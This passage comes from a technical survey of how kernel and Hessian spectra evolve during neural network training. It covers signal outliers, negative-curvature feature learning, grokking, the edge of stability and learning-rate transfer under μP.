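The cause of the tails is unsettled. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) rules out the simplest explanation, that individual weights are heavy-tailed, because measurements show they are not. Correlations in the data could pass into the weights during training. Repeated multiplication by random factors near the border of stability can also produce heavy tails.

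The pattern is less regular in real data. A small convolutional network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes reached 79 per cent accuracy with gradient descent, which left the NTK spectrum unchanged. It reached 84 per cent with stochastic gradient descent and 86.4 per cent with Adam, which produced the heaviest tail. No new outlier appeared, because the initial NTK already had several. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT to classify tweets, the top CK eigenvalue fell and then rose, while its eigenvector became more aligned with the labels.

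### When a learned signal leaves the bulk

Like an outlier inherited from the inputs, a learned one appears only above a threshold, and a simple matrix shows why. Let $A$ be a random symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues follow the semicircle law between $-2$ and 2, and add a signal $\theta uu^\top$, where the unit vector $u$ is independent of $A$. If $w$ is an eigenvector of the sum with eigenvalue $\lambda>2$, then $w=\theta(u\cdot w)(\lambda I-A)^{-1}u$. Taking the inner product with $u$ gives

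$$\theta\;u^\top(\lambda I-A)^{-1}u=1.$$

For a large matrix, the factor after $\theta$ is close to the average of $1/(\lambda-a)$ over the eigenvalues $a$ of $A$. This average increases as $\lambda$ approaches the bulk, but never exceeds 1. The equation therefore has a solution only if $\theta>1$, at $\lambda=\theta+1/\theta$. For example, a signal of strength 0.9 does not visibly change the spectrum, while one of strength 2 produces an outlier at 2.5, and the squared cosine of the angle between its eigenvector and $u$ is 0.75.

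One gradient step can be enough to cross such a threshold. *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (2022) found an outlier in the CK after a single step on the first-layer weights, with the same alignment that Fan and Wang had seen after full training. A simplified Gaussian model predicted the outlier's location, though the paper only conjectures that the model is exact.

After several steps, the signal is no longer independent of the noise, because each gradient depends on the initial weights. Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2026), in *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks*, solved this case for the weight matrices of wide networks. At each step, each training example adds the product of a backward vector and a forward vector to a hidden weight matrix. If the number of steps and the batch size stay fixed as the width grows, these additions have finite rank, so the Marchenko-Pastur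 bulk does not move. The outliers are the points where the determinant of a certain matrix is zero. This matrix has four rows for each added product, so long runs require a lot of computation.

The predictions matched the outliers in tanh networks with three hidden layers. In residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, where solving the equations would take too much computation, the bulk stayed in place for thousands of steps while a few singular values left it. Networks of width 256 and 2,048 behaved similarly.

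### A negative outlier that points to the features

Outliers in the Hessian can drive learning as well as reflect what has been learned. In *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Montanari and Wang (2026) study networks with one hidden layer and Gaussian inputs, where the target depends on only a few directions in the input space. The number of training inputs $n$ and their dimension $d$ grow at a fixed ratio, and only the first layer is trained.

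Gradient descent learns some of these directions within a fixed number of steps. Others are hard, meaning that the input's component along them averages to zero for any given label and components along the remaining target directions. If the target is a generic symmetric function of two coordinates, gradient descent learns the direction of their sum, but the direction of their difference is hard. Montanari and Wang proved that, to leading order, the weights stay orthogonal to the hard directions for any fixed number of steps.

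Learning a hard direction requires negative curvature. With a convex loss and many neurons, the smallest Hessian eigenvalues come from the residual part, up to an error of order $1/m$. For neuron $j$, with weights $w_j$ and bias $b_j$, the relevant block is proportional to

$$\frac1n\sum_i\ell_i'\,\phi''(w_j\cdot x_i+b_j)\,x_ix_i^\top.$$

With unlimited data, this matrix can have an unusually low eigenvalue along a hard direction, because the errors depend on the input's component in that direction. Sampling noise widens the bulk and hides this eigenvalue when there is little data. Montanari and Wang derived the ratio $n/d$ above which a negative outlier separates from the bulk, with an eigenvector partly aligned with the hard directions.

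In the main example, the label is the square of one coordinate, and a single neuron with the smooth activation GELU is trained to find that coordinate. The predicted threshold is about six examples per dimension. In simulations with up to 4,000 dimensions, gradient descent from a random start began to succeed close to this value. The best known spectral algorithm needs only half an example per dimension.

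The theory also offers an explanation for grokking, in which test error falls long after training error. The weights start with a component of about $1/\sqrt d$ along the hidden direction. If a negative eigenvalue multiplies this component by 1.1 at each step, it takes about 45 steps to reach order 1 in 5,000 dimensions. Growth can be much slower near the threshold, where the eigenvalue barely separates from the bulk. During this time, the network can reduce its training loss by overfitting. In a run with 17.5 examples per dimension, training loss fell first. The neuron aligned with the hidden direction later, and the gap between training and test loss closed.

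The theorem describes the Hessian after a fixed number of steps. The simulations support the hypothesis that gradient descent then follows the negative outlier all the way to the hidden direction.

### The edge of stability

In full-batch gradient descent with step size $\eta$, the top Hessian eigenvalue tends to rise to $2/\eta$ and then hover there. Researchers call the rise progressive sharpening and the plateau the edge of stability. A constant kernel cannot produce this behaviour, because with squared loss it fixes the top eigenvalue at $\lambda_{\max}(\Theta)/n$ throughout training.

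The linear network from the start of this section shows what a moving kernel adds. In the feature-learning scaling, a step of finite size changes its kernel by exactly

$$K_{t+1}-K_t=\eta r\,(\eta rK_t-4f).$$

When $\eta$ is small and the output is still below the target, $r$ is negative and $f$ is positive, so the kernel grows. At the threshold, where $\eta K=2$, the right side becomes $-2\eta(r^2+2yr)$. Above the threshold, each step overshoots the target, so the error changes sign. The $2yr$ term then roughly cancels over two steps, but $-2\eta r^2$ is always negative, so the oscillation shrinks the kernel. With $\eta=0.8$, the threshold is $K=2.5$. Gradient descent ends at $K\approx2.04$, whereas gradient flow ends at $2.83$.

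The same mechanism, called self-stabilisation, operates in larger networks. If the parameters jump between $+s$ and $-s$ along the top eigenvector, the average gradient is approximately

$$\nabla\mathcal L+\frac{s^2}{2}\,\nabla\lambda_{\max}(H).$$

The second term acts as a penalty on the top eigenvalue. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) points out that this penalty affects each training example differently, depending on how closely the example's gradient aligns with the direction in which the top eigenvalue increases. In the linear network, the oscillation dies out once the single error is gone. With many inputs, errors along other eigenvectors remain and can keep raising the top eigenvalue, so the balance persists. *Edge Flow* (2026) models this balance in continuous time and reproduces the loss spikes and the oscillations of the top eigenvalue.

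It is less clear why the eigenvalue rises. According to *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026), it rises when a step down the loss gradient also increases it. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* notes that earlier theories assumed this condition without explaining it. In the linear example, however, the eigenvalue rises because both layers have to grow to fit a target larger than the initial output.

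### The eigenvectors at the edge

While the top eigenvalue hovers, the eigenvectors of the NTK keep rotating. Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025), in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, measured how well the kernel matches the targets with the quantity

$$\frac{y^\top\Theta y}{\|y\|^2\,\|\Theta\|_F},$$

which is 1 if the NTK's only nonzero eigenvalue belongs to $y$. They trained a four-layer network on about 2,000 images from two CIFAR-10 classes, using several learning rates and stopping at roughly the same loss. Larger learning rates led to higher alignment, mainly because more of the target lay along the leading eigenvectors.

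The alignment rose fastest while the top Hessian eigenvalue was falling. Between steps 96 and 102, the alignment rose by 0.029 as the eigenvalue fell, then dropped by 0.021 over the next 15 steps as the eigenvalue rose. A vision transformer showed the same staircase pattern.

For a linear network with one hidden layer, Jiang and colleagues explain this by writing the kernel as $c^2XX^\top+vv^\top$, where $c$ is the size of the output weights and $v$ is a vector that gradually aligns with the targets. The top eigenvalue depends mainly on $c^2$, because the data have one dominant direction. Above the threshold, the oscillation reduces $c^2$ but increases $\|v\|^2$, through a term of order $\eta^2$ that is absent from gradient flow. The target part of the kernel, $vv^\top$, therefore grows relative to the data part, $c^2XX^\top$.

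The proof assumes that only one eigenvalue is unstable and that the weights have rank one. A separate experiment provides evidence for the nonlinear case. Jiang and colleagues ran a smoothed version of gradient descent that includes the penalty on curvature, and switched the penalty off at several points. Each time, the alignment ended up lower than with the penalty on.

When the kernel changes during training, the targets that are slow to learn can change too. In lazy training, where the kernel barely changes, a target along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues remains slow to learn for the whole run. At the edge of stability, the kernel's leading eigenvectors can rotate towards the target, and larger learning rates make them rotate further.

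### Learning rates that transfer across widths

The best learning rate for a small network can be reused on a large one under μP, but generally not in the NTK parametrisation. *Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer* connects this difference to the top Hessian eigenvalue. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 under μP, this eigenvalue, rescaled to include the width factor in the learning rate, rose to about $2/\eta$ at every width. In the NTK parametrisation, it reached lower values in wider networks because their kernels changed less.

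The eigenvalues at the edge agree partly because the step size alone determines the threshold $2/\eta$, so comparing networks of different depths is more informative. In residual networks whose scaling also accounts for depth, the eigenvalue stayed further below the threshold as depth increased, but its path was nearly the same for all depths, and the learning rate still transferred. The eigenvalue therefore does not need to reach the edge for the learning rate to transfer. This result also counts against the statement in *SGD at the Edge of Stability* that the networks at the edge are precisely those that learn features.

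Lauditi and colleagues calculated how the NTK spectrum changes during training in deep linear networks whose width, input dimension and number of inputs grow in proportion. The top NTK eigenvalue predicted the largest stable learning rate. Both were nearly independent of width under μP but depended strongly on it in the NTK parametrisation.

This seems to conflict with *Super Consistency*, which found that the top NTK eigenvalue under μP drifted between widths, with the drift growing roughly as the square of the training time. The loss function probably explains the difference. The networks in that experiment used cross-entropy, whose second derivative enters the Hessian but not the NTK, so the top Hessian eigenvalue can stay at the same level while the top NTK eigenvalue changes.

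### How much of the fixed-kernel picture survives

The initial kernel can remain a good approximation early in training if the steps are small. In the linear network under feature-learning scaling, $K$ has risen by 12 per cent when the network has fitted half its target, and by 41 per cent at the end of training. Wang and colleagues proved that for a fixed number of steps with a fixed learning rate, the changes in the CK and NTK vanish as $n$, $d$ and $m$ grow together. This guarantee is weak because, in their scaling, such steps also leave the training loss almost unchanged. Useful learning rates grow with $n$, and a single large step can create an outlier in the spectrum.

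The bulk keeps its shape much longer. For networks with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent on the first-layer weights, Wang and colleagues proved that the Frobenius norms of the changes in both kernels stay below a constant throughout training, if the network is wide enough relative to $d$ and the learning rate is below a limit proportional to $n$. The squared shifts of the eigenvalues add up to at most the square of that norm. If the norm is 1, at most 100 eigenvalues can move by more than 0.1, however many there are. The limiting density therefore stays the same, but a few eigenvalues can leave the bulk, and these can be the ones whose eigenvectors align with the labels.

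Widening a network brings its kernel closer to constant during training only in parametrisations with a lazy infinite-width limit, such as the NTK parametrisation. Under μP, a wider network follows the feature-learning limit more closely, and its kernel still changes during training.

In networks with many outputs, even the bulk changes. When Lauditi and colleagues trained a residual network on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the bulk of a hidden weight matrix's spectrum shifted left and grew a right tail. In language models trained on four billion tokens, the weight spectra no longer resembled a fixed bulk with a few outliers. These models choose among about 50,000 tokens, far more than their width (768 in one example), so the gradient updates no longer have low rank relative to the width. For a linear network whose number of outputs is proportional to its width, Lauditi and colleagues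 calculated the new bulk after one gradient step. Its shape over a full training run remains an open problem.
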